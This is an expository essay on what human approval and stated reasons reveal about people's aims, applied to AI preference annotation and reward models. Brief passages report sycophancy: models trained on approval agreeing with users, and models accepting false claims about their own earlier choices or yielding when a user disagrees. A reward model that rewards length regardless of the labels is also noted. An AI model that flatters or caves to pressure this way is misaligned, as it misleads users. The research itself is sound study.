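The 68% is an upper limit, because it includes any student who kept her verdict for a reason she still believed. A second experiment, which the original report leaves out, offers some further support. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a later description of it by Haidt and Björklund. Half the participants were given a distracting task, and they were dumbfounded more often but their verdicts did not change, as we would expect if defending a verdict takes effort and reaching it does not.

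### Did anyone believe that no harm was done?

The interviewer's challenge works only if the students accept the story as told. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's details, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

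Royzman and colleagues then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer recited the reassuring details and concluded that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 disapproving students who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students endorsed from a printed list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 looked dumbfounded, agreeing at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed there would be no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

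In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who disapproved without having a reason to. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the siblings did no harm and also held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had nevertheless said that the act was not OK, so the researchers interviewed them. One withdrew her verdict and another gave up the principle. A third explained that by "not OK" he had meant that society disapproves, not that he did. The researchers counted only the fourth, one person in 53, as dumbfounded.

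The third student recorded disapproval he did not feel, and other reactions can be misreported in the same way. For example, an annotator might report what she thinks her employer wants.

If Royzman and colleagues are right, disapproval of Julie and Mark is fairly good evidence of the ordinary aim of protecting people from harm. An observer could miss this if they assumed that the students believed everything in the story. But the data do not settle whether belief in harm caused the disapproval. The researchers acknowledge that people who find an act wrong also tend to infer that it must hurt somebody, and in the third study they asked about harm four weeks after the students gave their verdicts.

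### Endorsing a reason and being moved by it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) that people can endorse a reason that played no part in their decision. In their imagined example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend John adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is a good reason to stay at home, and Pat accepts it, but he had decided before John mentioned it.

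McHugh and colleagues gave the sibling story to 110 people, and 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." When they excluded everyone who endorsed a principle about harm or norms, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had also mentioned the principle in their own words, 52 remained and eight were dumbfounded.

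They also found that 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned it. Clearly, endorsing such a principle doesn't always lead to condemnation. But the stricter test has a weakness too. It treats a reason as inactive if the person did not write it down, although someone may respond to a risk that she cannot put into words. (Whether people can report the causes of their reactions is a large question in its own right.)

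Replications have found dumbfounding fairly regularly, but at rates well below 68%. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), people admitted having no reason in 17% of interview responses, and in 20% and 16% of responses in two computer versions. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested samples from China, India, and mainly the Middle East and North Africa. For the last group, it replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with less offensive ones about a broken promise and a family that eats its dead dog.

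| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals a drug | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing one person off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Incest | 17% | 18% | – |
| Eating flesh from a discarded corpse | 31% | 24% | – |
| Broken promise | – | – | 9% |
| Eating the family dog | – | – | 16% |

The share of participants who admitted having no reason was about as high for the bridge story as for the incest story, although the researchers had classed the bridge story as one that people reason about. Dumbfounding is therefore not limited to disgusting taboos. Some participants may also have chosen "I can't think of a reason" to avoid typing one. The evidence supports a modest version of Haidt's claim, that on many subjects some people make moral judgments they can't defend. It doesn't show that most moral disapproval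 is like this.

### Blame follows outcomes more than wrongness does

A person can disapprove of the same act in different ways. The psychologist Fiery Cushman demonstrated this in his 2008 paper *Crime and Punishment*, in which participants read short stories that separately varied what a character wanted, what she believed would happen, and whether anyone was hurt. Participants judged how wrong her action was mainly by her beliefs and desires. When they judged how much blame or punishment she deserved, they also considered whether she had caused harm.

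Suppose Maria hears about two drivers who each glance at a phone for three seconds on the same street. One car bumps an empty kerb and the other breaks a cyclist's leg. If Maria follows the pattern Cushman found, her ratings out of 7 might look like this:

| Maria's verdict | Driver who hit the kerb | Driver who hit the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it to look at the phone? | 5 | 5 |
| How much blame does the driver deserve? | 3 | 6 |

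Maria's ratings are consistent. She finds the drivers' choices equally wrong because they made the same choice with the same knowledge, but she blames one driver more because only that driver injured somebody. An observer who saw only her blame ratings might conclude that she doesn't much mind drivers looking at phones, while one who saw only her wrongness ratings might conclude that she doesn't care whether the cyclist gets hurt.

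Cushman explains the pattern with two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person had in mind. He supports this with a result about failed attempts. A man tries to kill a rival with an ingredient to which he wrongly believes the rival is allergic. Participants blamed him less if the rival died from something else in the meal than if the rival survived, though his intention and action were the same in both versions. On Cushman's account, the death leads people to look for its cause, and they blame the man less when they find that it wasn't his ingredient.

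A simpler explanation of Maria's ratings is that the injury makes her think the second driver was more careless. Royzman and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Hershey in which people rated a decision as worse after a bad result, even though they were supposed to ignore the result. Cushman's stories stated what each person believed, which should limit such inferences, but readers may not have fully accepted this, just as readers of the Julie and Mark story did not accept everything they were told. This explanation doesn't easily account for the would-be poisoner, whose intentions were clear.

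People also respond to outcomes when real money is at stake. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (2009), Cushman and three co-authors had one player choose among dice that were more or less likely to split some money in that player's favor. A second player saw the choice and the roll, and could then reward or punish the first. The second player's response depended mostly on how the die landed. Cushman has suggested that responding to outcomes may be useful because people who are punished for the harm they cause learn to take more care. If so, a punishment is decent evidence of which outcomes the punisher wants to prevent, but poor evidence of what she thinks of the choice.

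People may also be reacting to someone's character. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were less often dumbfounded when justifying their judgement of a person who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying their judgement of the act. People who can't say what was wrong with eating a dead pet may easily say what it suggests about the owner. Their disapproval might then be evidence of the kind of people they want around them.

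### Quick reactions can be well informed

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that fast, emotional reactions like those in Haidt's model need not be crude. In his view, feelings such as liking and unease belong to a system that learns to estimate value and risk from experience and revises its estimates when things turn out differently than expected. This system can take in more than the person could list. A feeling that arrives without reasoning may therefore still be a response to reasons, as when a practised driver slows down before she can say what worried her.

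A card game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues described in 1997 shows what such learning might look like. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but carried penalties so large that players lost an average of $25 a card, while the other two paid less but left players with an average gain of $25 a card. Suppose a player's estimate of each deck starts at zero and, after each card she draws from it, moves a tenth of the way towards what she has just won or lost. After ten cards from a bad deck, her estimate will average −25 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about −$16. She could then feel uneasy about that deck without remembering any of the cards.

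Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before reaching for them, while still unable to explain why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The two teams disagree about whether the feeling came before the knowledge, but this hardly matters to an observer trying to learn what the players want, because on either view the unease reflects how much money the decks had cost them.

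Railton applies the argument to Julie and Mark by imagining siblings who play Russian roulette for fun. Nobody is hurt, and the experience brings them closer. Hardly anyone would say this made the game fine, because the siblings took a terrible risk. People may similarly sense that incest is dangerous for a family, and a good outcome doesn't mean there was no danger. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, 12 of the 21 students who disapproved chose the reason that the act could have harmed Julie and Mark emotionally, making it the most popular reason on the list.

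As Fine argues in reply to Haidt in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, automatic reactions can also start as judgements people reasoned about. Someone who gives up meat after long reflection may, years later, feel immediate distaste at the smell of bacon. Her distaste is involuntary, but it is still good evidence of an aim she chose.

How much an observer can infer from a learned feeling depends on how the person learned it. A cook gets feedback every time she tastes a sauce, but few people have any experience of incest or cannibalism. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn taboos by hearing that something is wrong, perhaps seeing disgust, and changing the subject. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and did not discuss the arguments.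 Someone who learns a reaction this way reliably learns what others condemn, but has little chance to learn why they condemn it or whether the reaction serves anything she cares about.

### Approval as a social act

People also approve and disapprove because of the effects they expect their reaction to have. Suppose Dana criticises a colleague, in front of their manager, for taking credit for someone else's work. She may want him to stop, she may want others to see that she is honest, or she may want the manager to like her. A private word would work just as well for stopping him, but it wouldn't help her reputation or win the manager's favour.

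Several experiments suggest that audiences matter. In 2007 Robert Kurzban and colleagues found that people paid more of their own money to punish someone who had behaved unfairly when others would know about it. Jillian Jordan and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who punished selfishness in an economic game won more trust from other players, and turned out to deserve it. Haidt describes a study in which people who were about to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their stated attitudes towards the partner's before the conversation began. Someone who merely wants a pleasant conversation may therefore seem to share her partner's aims. (AI systems trained on human approval can learn a similar habit of agreeing with their users.)

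Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, has proposed that a single mechanism causes much of this behaviour. *Social drives 1* (2025) compares the brain to a reinforcement learning system, whose reward function makes eating when hungry feel good and pain feel bad. Byrnes suggests that part of this function responds to how other people seem to feel, so we feel good when a friend or someone we admire seems pleased while thinking about us, and bad when they seem displeased. He calls this approval reward. He thinks that imagining their reaction produces a weaker version, which would explain why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

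This is a hypothesis. Nobody has identified the groups of brain cells that Byrnes thinks are responsible, and he argues for it mainly from how much everyday behaviour it would explain. One of his examples, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, is an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she hopes to become a doctor in 15 years. Byrnes thinks she keeps going because of the pride she feels now, when she tells her friends about the plan or imagines telling them.

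She may still really want to be a doctor. Byrnes claims that approval shapes real desires, including most of the desires that people endorse on reflection. This is a problem for David Lewis's view that to value something is to desire to desire it. If people mostly want the desires that would impress their friends, asking what someone wants to want may reveal what her friends admire. She may also sincerely care about it, and might keep caring if she moved to a city where nobody knew her.

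Approval reward more easily explains why people follow norms than why they punish those who break them. One reader of Byrnes's series illustrated the difficulty with an example in which Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, and Carol catches Ella lying. Carol can win Doris's approval by punishing Ella only if Doris takes the punishment as a sign that Carol values honesty. Doris will do so only if she has already seen people punish what they dislike. If nobody has ever done this, Carol gains no approval by punishing Ella, so the practice never begins.

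Byrnes accepted the point and suggested two stages. In the first, people get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's pleading threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy. In the second stage, people have noticed that others get angry about things they dislike, so Carol can use anger at Ella to show Doris what Carol dislikes. Byrnes admits he has not worked out the mechanism behind Alice's anger, and his revised account still needs a motive other than approval to explain the first punishments.

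If this is right, similar outbursts can be evidence of different wants. Alice's anger at Beth is good evidence that Alice wants pizza, while Carol's anger at Ella is good evidence that Carol wants Doris to think well of her and believes that Doris values honesty. Carol's anger doesn't show whether she cares about honesty herself, but an observer could begin to find out by watching how she responds to liars when Doris is away and will never hear of it.

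### Where approval is good evidence of aims

These accounts can all be true of the same person, because different processes may dominate on different subjects.

| If the reaction comes mainly from | It is good evidence of | It is weak evidence of her aims on |
|---|---|---|
| A gut feeling she picked up from her group (Haidt) | What she and her group find offensive | Taboos, and quarrels that involve her friends |
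| Beliefs about harm (Royzman and colleagues) | What she wants to protect, if the observer knows those beliefs | Stories and hypothetical cases whose details she may not accept |
| A search for who caused a harm (Cushman) | Which outcomes she wants to prevent | How people should choose when luck affects the result |
| Feelings trained by experience (Railton) | What has gone well or badly for her, often in more detail than she could state | Situations that are new to her or have changed since she learned |
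| A wish for approval (Byrnes) | Whose good opinion she wants, and what she thinks they admire | Fashion, politics and anything else she judges in front of people she wants to impress |

An observer who doesn't know which process produced a judgment can test for it by changing one thing at a time. If Maria's disapproval of a driver disappears when she learns that the cyclist was unhurt, she was reacting to the outcome. If a student stops condemning Julie and Mark once she is convinced that nobody will suffer, she was trying to prevent harm. The interviews with Royzman's students showed that students are hard to convince of this.

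When a cook tastes her soup alone and adds salt, she gives about as clear a sign of what she wants as anyone can give. She has made the soup many times, she finds out at once whether the salt helped, and nobody is watching. Her opinion of a stranger's accident, posted where her friends will read it, is a less clear sign because she lacks that experience and immediate feedback, and she has an audience.

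## Whether people know why they approve

The easiest way to find out why someone approves of something is to ask her. An annotator, for example, can say whether she picked the longer answer for its detail or to please her employer. If people can report the causes of their reactions accurately, their answers could distinguish between explanations that click data can't, however much of it is collected. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this by introducing a cause themselves and then asking people about it.

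### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, in what looked like a consumer survey. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been following a shopper's habit of holding off on choosing whatever they see first.

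In another of their experiments, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warm or cold. His accent, looks and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version rated them attractive, and most who saw the cold one rated them irritating. Students in the cold group denied that disliking the teacher had affected these ratings. They said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

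People also named causes that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib did not detectably change how moving readers found the extract, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who read the version without it had no reaction to the description to recall, but they predicted almost exactly the same effect.

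Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked what caused a reaction may rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than on any memory of how it came about. They are right when the theory happens to be right, so their reports should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate when it is not. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn say that people more often fail to know themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they want to avoid unwelcome thoughts.

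Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to their studies. They mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the reaction, so the studies leave open whether people could report a cause at other times, such as when interrupted while deciding.

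### What the shoppers could have known

Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, objects that failing to report a reason doesn't show that the person had no access to it. The shoppers didn't know that the experimenters would sort their choices by position. The experimenters also asked them an impossible question, which of several identical things was best, and it may be quite rational to give a psychologist an implausible answer to such a question and defend it.

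The effect of position is also a pattern across many people, which one shopper may have no way of noticing in herself. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers pick the rightmost pair. If position made no difference, about 25 would have picked it. Position may therefore have changed the choices of only 15 of the 40, and even the experimenters cannot tell which 15. A shopper who denies that position influenced her may be right.

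Her answer may also be true but incomplete. Perhaps she chose the last pair she handled because it felt softest. Its softness was then her motivating reason, which she can report. Its position explains why it felt softest, but she would need an experiment to discover that. An observer could trust her when she says she wants soft stockings, but shouldn't infer that she wants this pair more than the others. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptical readings of the stockings case are wrong about what introspection should reveal.

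### Choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet nobody had built a research programme on it. Their own method might support one. It can show a mismatch between the reasons people give and the causes of their choices in a single person, while the stockings study shows one only across a group.

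In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Each of the 120 participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose.

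Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they identified only afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

When participants explained choices they had not made, they were as specific, emotional and confident as when they explained real ones. Some gave reasons that fit only the photograph now in front of them, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only the photograph they had originally chosen, such as praising a smile when the woman now in front of them looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people routinely invent their explanations, even for choices they did make. The similarity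 does not establish this, because people might report real reasons when they have them and improvise fluently when they don't. But it does mean an observer cannot rely on fluency or confidence to tell real reasons from invented ones.

The researchers draw no conclusion about why participants missed the swaps. Participants may have forgotten the chosen face during the two seconds it was out of sight, or never taken in much of it. The researchers have no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps at once if they had been asked to look for them. People do somewhat better with flavours. Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and participants detected up to a third of the swaps overall and up to half when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

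In a 2012 study, many people defended moral positions they had just rejected. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked participants to rate their agreement with moral statements on a questionnaire. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper came away and exposed reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor emails now appeared to have agreed that it should. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed 33 to 50% of the reversals at the time, well above the rate for faces.

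### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped answers

Wu adapted the method to annotation. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset and justified half of their choices in writing. Four times, the justification page showed their rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The other answer was no longer visible, so participants had to rely on memory.

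Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Wu then had AI models sort the justifications by which answer each described, with manual checks.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the original answer | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
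| A reason too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant picked the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The swapped answer said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this swapped answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

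This is clearly an invented reason, but most of the undetected swaps did not produce one. Of the 111 justifications specific enough to match to an answer, 62% described the answer the participant had chosen, though it was no longer on the screen. These participants may have remembered what they liked and written it down without rereading. The vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", could apply to almost anything. Nine participants who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed a swap without reporting it.

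Wu tried the same thing on 15 AI models, which developers sometimes use in place of human annotators. Nine of them almost always objected when calmly told that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu had one model, DeepSeek-R1, state only its choice at first, it accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Most models also gave in when a user simply disagreed with them, even if they had reliably corrected the false claim when it was made calmly.

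### The click came before the swap

Wu takes the swaps to show that annotators' preferences are less stable than RLHF assumes. But the software recorded each choice before it displayed the wrong answer, so the label was the answer the participant picked, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps. An undetected swap therefore shows that she remembered her choice poorly or felt little attachment to it, not that the label was wrong.

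Undetected swaps would damage the training data if a developer trained on the written justifications or let annotators revise their choices on the page showing the wrong answer. The swaps may also be a sign that many choices were close calls, if people remember strong preferences better than weak ones. Showing annotators the same pair again tests the labels more directly, and repeated ratings often disagree. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. This is better evidence than the swaps that one person's label poorly predicts another's choice, although it cannot show whether people disagreed because of mistakes or because they wanted different things.

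### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Labels can be wrong for other reasons, such as haste or misreading, so it matters how much these errors weaken a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained reward models of two sizes, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured the reward margin, which is the average amount by which a model scores the annotators' preferred answer above the rejected one on pairs it has not seen. Wu estimates that reversing 16.3% of the labels halves the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halves the larger model's. These reversals are in addition to the errors already in the dataset.

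Developers would probably not notice, because they usually check accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Accuracy doesn't reflect the damage, partly because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the difference. The annotators pick the long answer 73 times in 100, which under the standard choice rule means a reward difference of 1. If an error reverses a random quarter of their labels, the long answer loses about 18 votes and gains about 7, which leaves it with 61.5. The rule now gives a difference of ln(61.5/38.5), or about 0.47. This is less than half the original difference, but accuracy is unchanged because the long answer still has the higher score.

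Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

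To test whether this matters in practice, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and graded the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were wrong, the selected answers were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Longer answers also tended to get higher scores from the corrupted model, so a reward model can apparently reward length even when the labels contain no preference at all.

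Errors do the most damage on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. In training, each pair adjusts the model in proportion to the probability it still gives to the answer marked as worse. That probability is about 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3, and 0.5 for a tie. So once the model has learned the obvious differences, it learns mostly from close calls.

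This cannot be the full explanation, because an obvious pair with a reversed label would have a weight of 0.95. Perhaps the many other obvious pairs counteract its effect, whereas the model has little besides the close pairs from which to learn fine distinctions. Wu's test is also harsher than real annotation, because Wu reversed every close call, while people who cannot tell two answers apart will guess and get about half of them wrong.

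### Reasons that people make up afterwards

An invented reason may still be useful to the person who invents it. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes rationalization as the reverse of rational action. A person acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. In one experiment the paper discusses, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more.

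Cushman argues that this apparent mistake is a useful fiction. Much of what people do comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which contain information that people have never put into words. A baby who pulls back from a drop by instinct doesn't yet believe that heights are dangerous. If she explains her behaviour by supposing that they are, she is wrong about why she pulled back but right about heights, and she can use the belief in situations that her instinct doesn't cover.

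What a person already knows limits how she can explain her own reactions. Someone who recoils from a snake wouldn't explain it by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows, because she knows that animals can't. If the snake turns out to be rubber, Cushman expects her to treat her recoil as a misfire and learn nothing from it. He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, with the person as her own observer. Unlike an outside observer's mistake about her aims, though, her own mistake may change them, because she may acquire the aim she inferred.

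Some evidence suggests that people's preferences shift to match the choices they made, or think they made. Cushman notes that after choosing between two similar items, people rate the chosen one higher and pick it more often in future. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether secretly swapping people's choices between faces affects their later choices, and Wu reports that it did. In another study that Wu cites, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Asking someone to explain a reaction can therefore change the wants that the observer hoped to measure.

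Several critics doubt that this happens much. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that the holiday experiment raised ratings by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Stafford likewise finds that the effects in classic studies are mostly modest. Dahl and Waltzer also dispute Cushman's example of mothers in Fiji, most of whom, he says, avoid certain seafood while pregnant simply because it is taboo. In interviews, most of them said they believed the food was risky. Cushman replies that a sensible person would change her mind only slightly in these experiments, because experimenters deliberately set up choices from which there is nothing to learn.

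Other critics accept that people invent reasons but think they do it for less admirable purposes. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people mainly want to look good to others. They cite a study in which having to justify a choice made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture values. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks people are protecting their self-esteem, and cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel imagine a customer who gets $20 in change instead of $1 and decides that such a careless cashier deserves to lose the money. If a friend refutes this reason, the customer will find another, because it was never her real motive.

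*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) grants that rationalization may bring out intuitions people could not otherwise reach, but denies that it is mostly right on average. In his reply, Cushman accepted that people rationalize to flatter themselves as well as to learn, and that the two deserve separate names. His defence is also limited as a basis for inferring people's aims, because he defines a useful desire as one that promotes survival and reproduction, and a person may care about other things.

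### What a stated reason is evidence of

Suppose an annotator says she picked the longer answer because it was more thorough. Before hearing this, the observer thought thoroughness and sheer length were equally likely to be the cause. Thoroughness is a respectable reason, so suppose she would give it 90% of the time if it was the cause and 80% of the time if length was. Her explanation then raises the probability that thoroughness was the cause from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. An onlooker could have guessed what she would say, just as the readers could predict the effect of a passage they had never seen. The observer would learn more from a reason that few people would think of unless it was the cause, such as that the shorter answer left out a drug interaction that once put her in hospital.

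The reason she gives is better evidence of what she thinks makes an answer good, or at least of what she expects her listener to think. It is more likely to be her own view if she has nothing to gain from the listener's good opinion. An observer can then learn that she values thoroughness, even if it played no part in this click. Her reason may also help predict what she will do next because, as Altay and Mercier point out, people who give a reason in public lose face if they later ignore it. For the same reason, a procedure that uses guided reflection to find out what people want may partly create the wants it records.

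To find out whether the stated reason caused the reaction, an observer has to change the feature it mentions. Dahl and colleagues asked people whether it would be wrong to push one man to his death to save five others. In their first study, 81% said yes, and nearly half of those explained that the man had nothing to do with the situation. In the second study, the man had tried to kill the five, and only 27% said it would be wrong to push him. The reason people gave did influence verdicts, but as with the stockings, the experiment shows this for the group and not for any one person in it.

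## What ratings of AI answers measure

When an annotator scores an AI answer 87 out of 100, developers usually treat the number as a measurement of how much she likes it. Her explanation may not reveal what caused the score, but a simpler check is to have her rate the same answer again. If the two scores differ widely, they are not a reliable measure of how much she likes it.

### Answers from people with no opinion

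The political scientist Philip Converse ran this check on political opinions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the same Americans' answers to the same questions two years apart. On several issues, a person's first answer hardly predicted the second. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes substantially when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

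One of Converse's questions was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers fitted a simple model in which a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. Suppose 20 people in 100 firmly support a policy and the other 80 answer at random. About 60 will say they support it, and about 60 will say so two years later. The policy appears to have steady majority support, although 80 of the 100 people have no view.

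The coin tosses do not change the result, because they split evenly and the 20 real supporters decide the majority. But if the 80 tended to pick whichever option came first, the order of the options could decide it instead. Developers who collect ratings therefore need to know whether the empty ones are biased, as well as how many there are.

### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

People can also have real likes and dislikes without having a fixed ranking. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a smaller chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 73% of participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one.

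Suppose Ana can choose between a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, each worth $9 on average. She takes the 90% chance, but says she would sell that bet for no less than $8 and the other for no less than $12. Her prices imply that the first bet is worth $8 to her and the second $12, so her choice implies that she prefers $8 to $12, which is absurd.

A common explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, from whatever is salient at the time. Ana's answers still contain some information, because she likes both good odds and big prizes, but she has no settled view of how much of one she would trade for the other.

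Annotators show a similar pattern. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four AI models, then ranked the conversations and rated them out of 100. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, though some of these mismatches may be near ties. Participants' behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

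Participants' general views seemed steadier. When they were shown the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This agreement is not conclusive, because people in the swapped-choice experiments also endorsed answers they had never given. But someone could easily have a lasting preference for factual answers and still be unsure whether to rate a particular answer 60 or 80.

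### The same answer with different scores

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what ratings reflect before deciding how to combine them. They sort ratings into four types and look for each type among people who gave the same answer different scores.

| Type of rating | What one person scored, and how | Suggested treatment | Cases out of 44 |
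|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Discard it or give it little weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference: it depends on what stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the task or a misreading produced the score | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
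| Genuine preference: a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is good: 63 and 85 | Train on it | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the annotator's score for the neutral reply about Kanye West depended on whether it struck her as balanced or evasive at the time.

The cases come from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that one person gave to nearly the same content, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. But in 70 of the 136, only the prompts were identical, so the participant may have liked one answer better. When the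 researchers kept only pairs with the same prompt, answer and AI model, 44 remained, with scores that differed by 35 points on average.

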